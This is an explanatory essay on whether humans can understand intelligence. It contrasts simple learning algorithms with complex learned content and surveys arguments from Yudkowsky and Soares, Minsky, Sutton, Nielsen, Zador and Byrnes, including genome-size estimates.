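# Can humans understand intelligence? Learning algorithms compared with unsolved mathematics

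## What it would mean to understand intelligence

Intelligence, in the loose sense used in this debate, is whatever lets a person, animal or machine learn from experience and solve unfamiliar problems. Humans have it and now build machines that show a good deal of it, but nobody can fully explain how a brain or a large artificial neural network arrives at its answers. Philosophers, neuroscientists, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether this gap is temporary. Some expect researchers to develop a theory of intelligence eventually, as they did for fire. Others think there may always be more to discover about intelligence, or that human minds may be unable to understand it all.

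Some people want to know whether humans can understand intelligence because they are trying to forecast AI. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) argued in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that the answer affects how suddenly human-level AI will appear. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sharp leap because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet (*Foom & Doom 1*). Other people want to know whether there can be a mature science of minds. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare present-day AI to alchemy and ask whether a counterpart to chemistry is possible, since that affects whether people could build a machine far more capable than themselves and survive it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), has the nearer goal of a theory of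 how neural networks train, which would do for them roughly what mechanics does for moving bodies.

### A learner with one weight

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that is easiest to see in a very small program. Suppose the program predicts one number, y, by multiplying another number, x, by w, a single adjustable number, or weight, that starts at 0. After each prediction, the program receives the right answer, calculates the error (the right answer minus the prediction) and adds 0.1 × error × x to w.

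The program first receives the pair x = 1, y = 2. It predicts 0, the error is 2, and w becomes 0.2. It then receives x = 2, y = 4. It predicts 0.4, the error is 3.6, and w rises by 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72, to 0.92. Both pairs fit the relation y = 2x, and if the program keeps receiving them in turn, w approaches 2.

The update rule is a learning algorithm, the fixed procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience. The value w has reached is learned content, meaning whatever the algorithm has built up from experience. The rule fits on one line whatever the data. If the pairs had been (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same rule would have moved w towards 3, and neither 2 nor 3 appears in the rule.

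Large networks learn by the same kind of rule. In the notation of Simon and colleagues, a basic version is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights, L measures how badly the network is doing, ∇L is the direction in which L increases fastest, and η is the step size. With one weight, η = 0.1 and L = ½(y − wx)², this is exactly the rule above. The same line works for a network with billions of weights, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody has read, and reading them would not help much in understanding the network.

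### Three things people may be asking

Understanding intelligence may mean understanding a learning algorithm, such as the one evolution built into the brain or the one engineers use to train a network. This is what Byrnes means when he says that intelligence has a simple core. An account of the algorithm would explain how a system can come to know things, and it could be complete without mentioning anything the system knows.

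An account of learned content, by contrast, would explain why a chess player saw a particular sacrifice, or which of a network's weights make it classify a photograph as a cat. Most of what an adult knows is learned content. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give the example of balloons in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and presumably nobody is born knowing this. There are a great many such facts, and they have to be learned from the world because they do not follow from any principle.

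A further question is how best to think. *An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, treats "How should one think?" as a better version of "What's intelligence?" The question applies even to the one-weight learner, whose step of 0.1 may not be the best. With a step of 0.25, the pair (2, 4) would bring w to exactly 2 in a single update, whatever its previous value. But if the measurements of y are noisy, that step makes w jump after every stray reading at x = 2, and a smaller step does better because it in effect averages over many readings. The best step depends on the data, so nobody could work it out by studying the rule alone.

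A neuroscientist might one day know the brain's learning algorithm completely and still not know how a given mathematician found her proof, or whether a better method existed. The distinction between the algorithm and what it learns is not perfectly sharp, because, as Kaarel points out, people also acquire new ways of learning. Language, for example, is central to how humans learn, and no newborn has it. The rule in the one-weight program never changes, but it is disputed whether anything in a person counts as the one rule that produces everything else.

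### Specification and understanding

A specification is a complete description from which someone could build or run a system. To understand the system, a person must also be able to explain why it works and predict how it would behave if something about it changed.

For the one-weight learner, the specification is the prediction formula, the starting value and the update rule. A person could run the program without knowing why w settles. It settles because each update multiplies the distance between w and 2 by 1 − 0.1x². This factor is 0.9 for x = 1 and 0.6 for x = 2, so every round through the two pairs leaves 54 per cent of the distance, and ten rounds leave about a fifth of one per cent. Someone who knows this can also predict what will go wrong with other data. If the program receives only the pair (5, 10), the factor is −1.5, so each update moves w past 2 to a point one and a half times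 as far away, and w never settles.

Researchers can specify a large trained network completely, but they mostly can't explain how it works. Lillicrap and Kording observed in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. After training, researchers also have all of the network's millions of weights and can compute any intermediate step. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Simon and colleagues agree that nothing about the training process is hidden. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the data, the architecture and the learning rule interact in ways that are hard to follow.

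A highly capable system can still be explainable. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on handwritten code. Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone can inspect a piece of that code and see what it is for. They are less sure that a large language model has a description that is both complete and short, because the mechanism behind a single behaviour may be spread across a thousand places in the weights.

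People can understand something without being able to predict everything about it. They understand fire, though they may never be able to look at a burning log and say which splinter will become the first ember to float off to the west, to use another example from Yudkowsky and Soares. Requiring a theory of intelligence to forecast every word a person will say would hold it to a standard that chemistry does not meet. But it is just as easy to ask too little of a theory. One that captures only what all intelligent systems share might leave out most of what makes any one of them good at something.

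It also matters whether one person has to understand intelligence or a group can do it together. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen accepts that one person may never understand everything human genes contribute to the brain's design, but thinks a group of specialists might. People already understand airliners this way. Group understanding is a weaker standard, though. If a system works because of how thousands of parts combine, each specialist could understand a part without anyone understanding why the whole system works.

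Saying that humans can understand something in principle leaves out how long it would take them and the chance that they never think of the idea. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* remarks that much of what makes a modern language model work would fit into a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to discover. An explanation can therefore be easy to follow even if it was very hard to find. In the discussion under Kaarel's notes, Byrnes says that if any mathematics is forever beyond humans, it will be for some mundane reason, such as having too few neurons to hold it all in mind at once. Whether to call that a limit in principle or only in practice is partly a matter of choice, because a person with ten times the neurons is logically possible but doesn't exist.

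### Five ideas from logic and computing

Anyone who compares the study of minds with mathematics, or claims that some limit on knowledge is absolute, relies on a few ideas with exact meanings.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so definite that a machine could follow them. An old example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Starting with 48 and 18, it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6.

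A formal proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If S means "the number after", then 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, and two axioms define addition: x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first gives S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0, which means 1 + 1 = 2. A computer can check every step without understanding what a number is. It could even find proofs blindly, by trying all strings of symbols in order of length, and would eventually reach a proof of anything provable. Kaarel, who raises this case, denies that such a searcher would be intelligent. The size of the search supports this view, since with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

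The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that run 010101… have low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program would reproduce them. A program can reproduce a trained network's weights if it contains the training code, the starting values and the data, but the data may be enormous. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this as a concern for theories of vision, since a description of how vision works might have to include all of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many such networks train.

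A short program may still explain very little. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play although 255,168 different games are possible, with Go, where nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. But perfect Go is also simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a few pages of code could search every line of play to the end of the game. That search would take far longer than the age of the universe, and as far as anyone knows, no program for perfect Go is both short and fast. Short programs may also be hard to read. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* points out that a fully compressed object looks like noise, because any pattern left in it would allow more compression. The shortest description of a mind could therefore be among the least readable.

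A class of questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The answer is often easy to find, but nobody knows it for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. His theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not imply that the answer for this program, or any other particular program, can never be found. For a related reason, no algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

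Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser soon strengthened it. The theorem applies to any formal system that contains basic arithmetic, has proofs a machine can check, and is consistent, meaning that no statement can be both proved and refuted in it. In every such system, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted. Gödel constructed an arithmetical statement that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system, if it is consistent, will have other statements that can be neither proved nor refuted.

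### Four views

Many scientists expect intelligence to follow general principles that research can discover, as it did for fire and the motions of the planets. Byrnes and others claim more narrowly that the brain's learning algorithm is short enough for people to understand, because evolution had to fit it into a genome. Kaarel considers thinking an "infinite endeavour" like mathematics, in which the important work left to do will always exceed what has been done. Some philosophers hold that humans can never understand some parts of the mind, because minds built like ours cannot form the ideas needed to explain them.

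## The view that intelligence follows general principles that science can find

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this view in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard intelligence as a natural phenomenon that science has only begun to study, and they give four reasons to think people can understand it. In a shorter companion piece, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably".

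### Mysteries that science has solved

One reason for this view is that people have often wrongly declared something beyond understanding. Many philosophers and scientists once believed in vitalism, the doctrine that chemistry and physics could never account for living things. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were again coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Biochemists later explained much of what vitalists had attributed to it. Nielsen adds that in the 16th century only a foolish optimist could have expected one simple set of principles to cover stars, planets and comets, but in the 17th Newton's theory of gravity did so, and covered the tides as well.

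This record is skewed because a mystery counts against the pessimists once someone solves it, but an unsolved mystery never counts against the optimists, who can always answer that science needs more time. A fairer test would start from a list of mysteries made before anyone knew which would be solved. In 1880 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven riddles about the world and judged three of them permanently insoluble: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He did not include rational thought among the three. Physicists have since learned a great deal about matter, though he might have said that they had not answered his question. There is still no agreed explanation of sensation. One list can't establish a success rate, but this one gives a more mixed picture than a list of solved cases.

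The historical record shows that failing to understand something today is poor evidence that we never will. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine claiming that scientists a million years from now will understand little more about intelligence than scientists did in 2025. That prediction would be rash, but a pessimist doesn't have to make it, because scientists could learn much more in a million years and still leave a great deal unexplained.

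### Regularity

Besides pointing out that people have understood other things, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from regularity. Fire behaves in much the same way wherever it burns, so even people who knew no chemistry had reason to suspect a common cause, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers have no such cause. Intelligence looks more like fire, since every human has it and evolution found it by blind search through genomes. More or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also produced people who built nuclear reactors, and nobody had to evolve a brain area for reactors first. Human brains might instead have needed a separate specialisation for each thing people make, just as bee brains are suited to hives and cannot build dams. Since they did not, the genes must have repeatedly exploited some underlying pattern.

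This is good evidence that a pattern exists, but weaker evidence that people can grasp it, since natural selection exploited the pattern without anyone understanding it. For example, a given protein usually folds into the same shape, which is as clear a regularity as fire's. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts many of these shapes from the sequence of the protein's building blocks, but nobody has turned what it learned into rules that a person could apply with the same success. In Kolmogorov's terms, a thing is regular if some description of it is shorter than a full listing, but even a far shorter description can run to millions of pages.

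People understand why proteins fold at all because they understand the forces between atoms. A theory of intelligence might similarly explain why learning works, even if much of what learning produces remains too complicated to follow.

### Between neurons and everyday psychology

Neuroscientists can describe single neurons in detail, and anyone can explain behaviour in everyday terms, for example by saying that Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice. Very little is known about what lies between these levels. Yudkowsky and Soares think there must be something there to find, because a mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. She knows useful things about how her child works, although she couldn't write most of them down.

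They compare the missing knowledge to a mechanic's understanding of a differential, the set of gears that lets a car's wheels turn at different speeds. The mechanic can predict exactly how the gears will turn while they mesh properly, and he knows that his model stops working when the teeth wear down and slip.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim that minds can be modeled in this way with the example of people with amnesia, some of whom repeat the same joke word for word. The two infer that such a patient's brain performs much the same calculation each time. The calculation might involve a wish to spread joy, a wish to seem clever, the arrival of a nurse and a painting of a sailboat on the wall. Someone who understood the brain well enough could follow the steps from the painting to a joke about sailboats.

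Repetition alone would not show this, because a computer's random-number generator also repeats its output exactly when it starts from the same value, and that output has no meaning to discover. But a slight change in the starting value gives entirely different numbers, whereas the joke survives small changes in the patient's circumstances. The brain must be ignoring some differences and responding to others. An experimenter could find out which by taking down the painting, say, and waiting for the next joke. Even then, the path through the brain that produces the joke might involve more connections than anyone could summarise.

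### Progress already made

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that some questions about thinking that once seemed purely philosophical now have exact answers. One is what it means for a hypothesis to be simple. To many people, "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Ray Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity by the length of a computer program that produces the hypothesis's predictions. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's starting weight. Evidence then changes the relative weights of two hypotheses through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

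Suppose the program for the witch hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the one for Maxwell's equations, which is generous to the witch hypothesis. It then starts with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the equations. When a current is switched on beside a compass needle, the needle could settle in any of 36 directions. Maxwell's equations predict the right direction with near certainty. The witch could have sent the needle anywhere, so her hypothesis gives each direction a probability of 1/36. Because it would fit any result, it gains very little support from fitting the actual one. Four such trials, each with a different current, favour the equations by 36⁴, or about 1.7 million to one, which outweighs the witch hypothesis's initial advantage.

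This is progress, but it defines good reasoning without showing how a brain does it. Salamon and colleagues note that a general-purpose predictor of this kind would easily fit into 100 lines of Python if the computer running it were infinitely powerful. It is a separate problem to explain how a learner with limited time gets anywhere near that ideal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also count Deep Blue as progress, since people fully understand it. They concede that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study, but reply that one messy mind does not prove that every mind must be messy. In their example of a burning log, people understand fire but cannot predict the path of each ember. If large networks are like this, researchers may one day explain what all of them have in common but still be unable to explain most of what any one of them does.

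### A forecast from 2010

In 2010, Salamon and colleagues asked what it would mean for AI if intelligence had simple principles. They started from a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. If he was right, they expected human-level AI to come from a breakthrough, with little warning. Researchers who studied the brain would understand why it works before anyone could copy a whole brain neuron by neuron. Machines that surpassed people would be much better at designing their successors, so progress beyond the human level might be sudden. People might also understand such machines well enough to demonstrate they were safe. If intelligence was instead a collection of special tricks, AI would advance gradually through black-box methods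 and ideas copied from the brain, and the results would be too complicated for proofs.

AI since 2010 has not neatly followed either forecast. The leading systems are largely black boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the field has advanced by growing AIs rather than by understanding intelligence. Yet engineers built these systems with general learning rules short enough to write down, rather than a special trick for every task. A learning algorithm can be easy to read even when what it learns is not, but the 2010 forecasts treated intelligibility as a single quantity.

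As biological evidence, Salamon and colleagues cited studies that found correlations between brain size and intelligence among humans, among rats and across primate species. If intelligence comes from a general design, evolution could increase it by adding copies of existing structures, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding circuits. If it comes from special tricks, every gain needs a new trick, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. The correlations fit a general design better, but they are indirect evidence because larger brains may also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Even a perfect correlation would show only that more of the same tissue helps, not that anyone can explain what the tissue does.

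Complex learning has also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The common ancestor of humans and cephalopods resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems to evolve fairly easily from that starting point. Octopuses and vertebrates also evolved camera-like eyes separately, and their eyes are alike because the same laws of optics apply to both. Perhaps there are also laws of learning that apply to any learner. If so, people might discover them as they discovered the laws of optics.

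Salamon and colleagues also listed evidence against this view. The first nervous systems may have required a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most worlds with life, and observers would still find themselves on a world where it had happened. Human brains are very good at seeing and navigating but bad at long sums, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than a general ability to think. Human communities have gained from general inventions such as the scientific method, but also from specific ones such as potato farming. The paper concludes that its evidence, which it calls "extremely preliminary", "weakly" suggests that methods for designing intelligent systems may be relatively intelligible.

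### Minds made of many devices

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought there was no central principle to find. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." In his theory, a mind consists of many agents, each a simple process like a small part of a computer program. The agents work in different ways and often conflict, and a person's actions emerge from the negotiations among them.

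Minsky thought this diversity explained why a person can go a whole life without putting a fork in an eye or leaving by a window instead of a door, a reliability that people rarely notice. He doubted that any single method could be so reliable. When one method fails, a mind with many imperfect methods can switch to another or return to an older one, and it can remember which mistakes to avoid. In a 1994 reply to reviewers, which Nielsen quotes, Minsky added that the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly different architectures. He took this to show that a word like "intelligence" stands for complex assemblies of machinery.

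Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reached a similar view from evolution in their 1990s chapter *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*. The body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons because neither organ could do the other's job well. Choosing food and choosing a mate are also different problems, and someone who used the same circuits for both might choose a mate by the qualities that make food appealing. Natural selection should therefore have produced many specialised circuits, each suited to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly.

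Cosmides and Tooby apply this to learning as well. A learner that assumes nothing has endless possibilities to consider. Evolved circuits avoid this because they have "crib sheets", or built-in knowledge of the problems they deal with. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled ones. At two and a half months, infants are surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. Toddlers who hear a new word while an adult points at something assume that it names the whole object rather than a part. Different problems need different crib sheets, because the assumption that something has beliefs and desires helps a learner understand people but would mislead it about stones. Following the psychologist William James, Cosmides and Tooby hold that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

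This view offers another explanation of the handaxes and reactors. Human ancestors evolved good balance for walking on two legs, and it now also lets people surf. Cosmides and Tooby regard the ability to learn higher mathematics as a similar by-product. If they are right, people could have built reactors using many specialised devices that evolved for other purposes. But surfing is much closer to walking than reactor design is to anything a hunter-gatherer did. Something has to choose the right devices for an unfamiliar problem and combine them. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some circuits must integrate the output of others, and that some mechanisms use general methods of reasoning. If intelligence has a general principle, those circuits are a likely place to look for it.

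The more recent *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies that human intelligence is general. It points out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since he plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that brains could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even so, people could learn what they do learn by a simple method. The paper itself recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system trains by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as a way to acquire generic knowledge.

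### What different devices may have in common

Nielsen replies to Minsky that brain regions with different architectures may still follow common principles, just as comets and planets move differently under the same law of gravity. He cites an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Neurons there began to form groups that respond to particular visual directions, in a map like the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights that flashed from different directions. Tissue that normally learns to process sound can apparently learn to process sight if it receives signals from the eyes. But the tests measured only very crude vision, and Nielsen considers the experiment limited support for common principles. As evidence on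 the other side, he notes that people in all cultures share complex behaviours, such as music and the use of pronouns, and that many functions occupy similar places in everyone's brain.

People may be able to understand the mind's devices even if those devices have nothing in common. Hearts and livers work differently, yet physiologists can explain a great deal about both. Cosmides and Tooby expect psychologists to explain the mind's devices in the same way, by working out which problem each one evolved to solve. If they are right, the theory of intelligence will be long, but people may still be able to learn it. Minsky's version poses a greater difficulty, because specialists could understand every agent and still be unable to follow the interactions among them.

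Nielsen's own view is somewhere in between. He favours the idea of a simple algorithm mainly because optimists try more things, which is a reason to look for one but not evidence that it exists. He doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines. He also approves of the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the developments AI researchers were promising might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". If understanding intelligence took a hundred great ideas, it could still be a science, though a much larger one than McCarthy's handful of Einsteins and Maxwells suggests.

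### The bitter lesson

AI research provides a test that does not depend on brains, because researchers have tried both building in specialised knowledge and relying on general methods. From 70 years of such attempts, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes that general methods win by a large margin. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), recalls that chess researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later, search combined with learning beat hand-built Go programs. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it do better in the long run.

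Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is less encouraging for anyone hoping to understand them. He advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. So he expects the learning algorithm to be simple, but not what it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue because people understand its code, while Sutton cites it because it won by massive search. Both descriptions are accurate. A programmer can explain how Deep Blue chose its moves, but a full account of why it preferred one move to another might have to cover millions of positions.

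Language models look like further support for Sutton. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that these models use none of the grammatical parsers or logical notations that dominated AI in the late 20th century. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutton said that general methods had "just totally won".

Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, doubts that language models prove Sutton's point. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) suggests that they may work because of the scale of their human data and not just because of computation. Although linguists did not write the models' grammar, the models learned from text that people wrote. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that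 learn from their own experience to overtake them. If Rogers is right, the success of language models shows that a simple rule can absorb what people have discovered, but not that it can make the discoveries itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is better evidence that a simple rule can make discoveries, because it surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo without using human games, although the games it learned had fixed rules and clear winners.

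It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the general method. Rogers distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) rejects the hard reading and argues that scale is necessary but can't explain recent progress by itself. Sutton does not hold the hard reading either, since he said in an interview with IBM that more computing power helps but is not the core of intelligence. He also told Patel that when today's networks generalise well from one situation to another, it is because researchers have adjusted them until they do. If so, these systems work partly because of the judgement of the people who tune them, which no general principle yet explains.

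Sutton's candidate for the principle behind discovery is to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, a process he finds in evolution, scientific method, search and reinforcement learning (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*). This description is easy to understand and covers a great deal, but it does not specify which variations are worth trying or how to evaluate an idea without a score. Much of the difference between a good scientist and a bad one lies in those two skills.

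Sutton also doesn't think that AI researchers have found everything they need. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson in his essay is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

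## The view that the brain's learning algorithm is short enough to understand

Evolution has already produced a general learner, and every human embryo carries instructions for it in its DNA. Some people conclude that these instructions can't be very complicated. They reason that the genome is much too small to list the brain's connections, so most of what it specifies about the brain must be a procedure for learning. A procedure that fits into a genome, they argue, should be short enough for people, working together, to understand.

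This claim concerns only the learning algorithm. It is compatible with Sutton's view that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, because a short rule can produce any amount of learned content. But the genome might build in something other than a learning algorithm, and a short text can still be hard to understand.

### How much the genome can hold

Nielsen quantifies the argument in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, but Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text is predictable enough that it carries roughly one bit per letter, so 125 million bits is equivalent to 125 million letters, or about 25 million words. Someone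 who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could read that much in seven months.

The brain, by comparison, has about 100 trillion connections. Nielsen allows ten numbers for each and gets about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times as many. He concludes that the genome can specify only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that people working together could probably understand these.

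Nielsen relied on a chimpanzee sequence from the 2000s, which had gaps. Geneticists published complete ape genomes in 2025. These include long repetitive stretches that are hard to match between species, so the size of the difference depends heavily on how one counts them. The second row of the table uses an assumed difference of 15 per cent of the genome instead of Nielsen's 4 per cent. The last row uses the whole human genome, so it does not depend on how the repeats are counted.

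| Basis of the estimate | Bits | English words | King James Bibles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Nielsen's 125 million base pairs | 125 million | 25 million | 30 |
| Half of a supposed 15 per cent difference | 450 million | 90 million | about 110 |
| The whole human genome | 6 billion | 1.2 billion | about 1,400 |

The whole genome would take the same reader 27 years to read, though a large team could divide it up. It is a generous upper limit on the size of the brain's design, since it also includes instructions for the rest of the body and a great deal of DNA with no known function.

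Even so, the genome is far too small to list the brain's wiring. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimates fewer bits for the wiring than Nielsen does. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, and naming the targets of all 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is still about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

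Nielsen counts only the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees because he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie there. He admits that the key may be something the two species share. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. If he is right, an account of the learning algorithm has to cover DNA that humans share with other mammals, most of which Nielsen's figure excludes. But Nielsen notes that much of his 125 million bits may be minor fine-tuning, in which case the principles could be far shorter than any estimate in the table.

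### Information outside the genome

A genome works only inside an egg cell, which reads it and supplies its own enzymes, membranes and chemical layout. Similarly, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, depends on the programming language, and a language with a large built-in library allows shorter programs. If the cell resembles such a language, a short genome could produce a brain whose full description is much longer.

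In the slides for a talk also called *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador claims that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits, and he gives Dolly the sheep as his example. Dolly grew from the nucleus of one sheep's cell in another sheep's egg, and she resembled the sheep that supplied the nucleus. Because both donors were sheep, the example shows that the egg does little to make one sheep different from another, but not how much it contributes to the traits all sheep share.

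Nielsen's method partly avoids this objection. Human and chimpanzee eggs presumably work in much the same way, so what they both supply probably doesn't explain why only one grows into a human. Genes also specify the cell's enzymes, so the count already includes part of the library. It doesn't include the laws of chemistry, which determine much of what the genes produce. Genes list a protein's building blocks, for instance, but chemistry determines the shape into which they fold. The genome's length therefore limits how long the design can be, but not how hard it is to work out what the design produces.

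### Which parts of the brain learn

Byrnes is more specific than Nielsen about where in the brain the learning algorithm is. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he separates the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from those that do not. A part learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning. An artificial network with random starting weights also learns from scratch, as does, in a sense, an empty memory stick.

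Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum all learn from scratch. He defines the cortex broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth and consists of specific evolved circuits. One such circuit in the mouse brainstem detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. Steering circuits can change with experience, but only in limited ways. One in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises.

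In the discussion under Kaarel's notes, Byrnes describes what the genome builds as "a very finite legible learning algorithm", which can discover both facts and ways of thinking about them. An algorithm that learns from scratch isn't necessarily short. Byrnes says the cortex would still count as learning from scratch if 50,000 parts of it ran 50,000 wildly different algorithms. He doubts that they do, because he accepts cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture.

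Byrnes thinks that anyone who understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding all of it. Some areas have three layers of cells and others have six, with a fairly continuous series of forms in between. One algorithm with different settings could produce such a series, but two unrelated algorithms probably could not, since nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that keep the program useful at every step.

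Sur's rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex began to process sight, fit the hypothesis that different areas of the cortex share a learning algorithm. This result would be surprising if the auditory cortex could only run an algorithm for sound. But the disorder in the new visual map suggests that the tissue may already have been partly specialised. The auditory and visual cortex also both normally process signals from the senses, so the experiment did not test whether areas involved in planning work the same way. It also did not test whether the shared algorithm, if there is one, is simple.

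If the cortex starts out useless, newborns must rely on the rest of the brain. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He warns that evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, so the surprise at solid objects that Cosmides and Tooby report in infants of two and a half months may not be innate.

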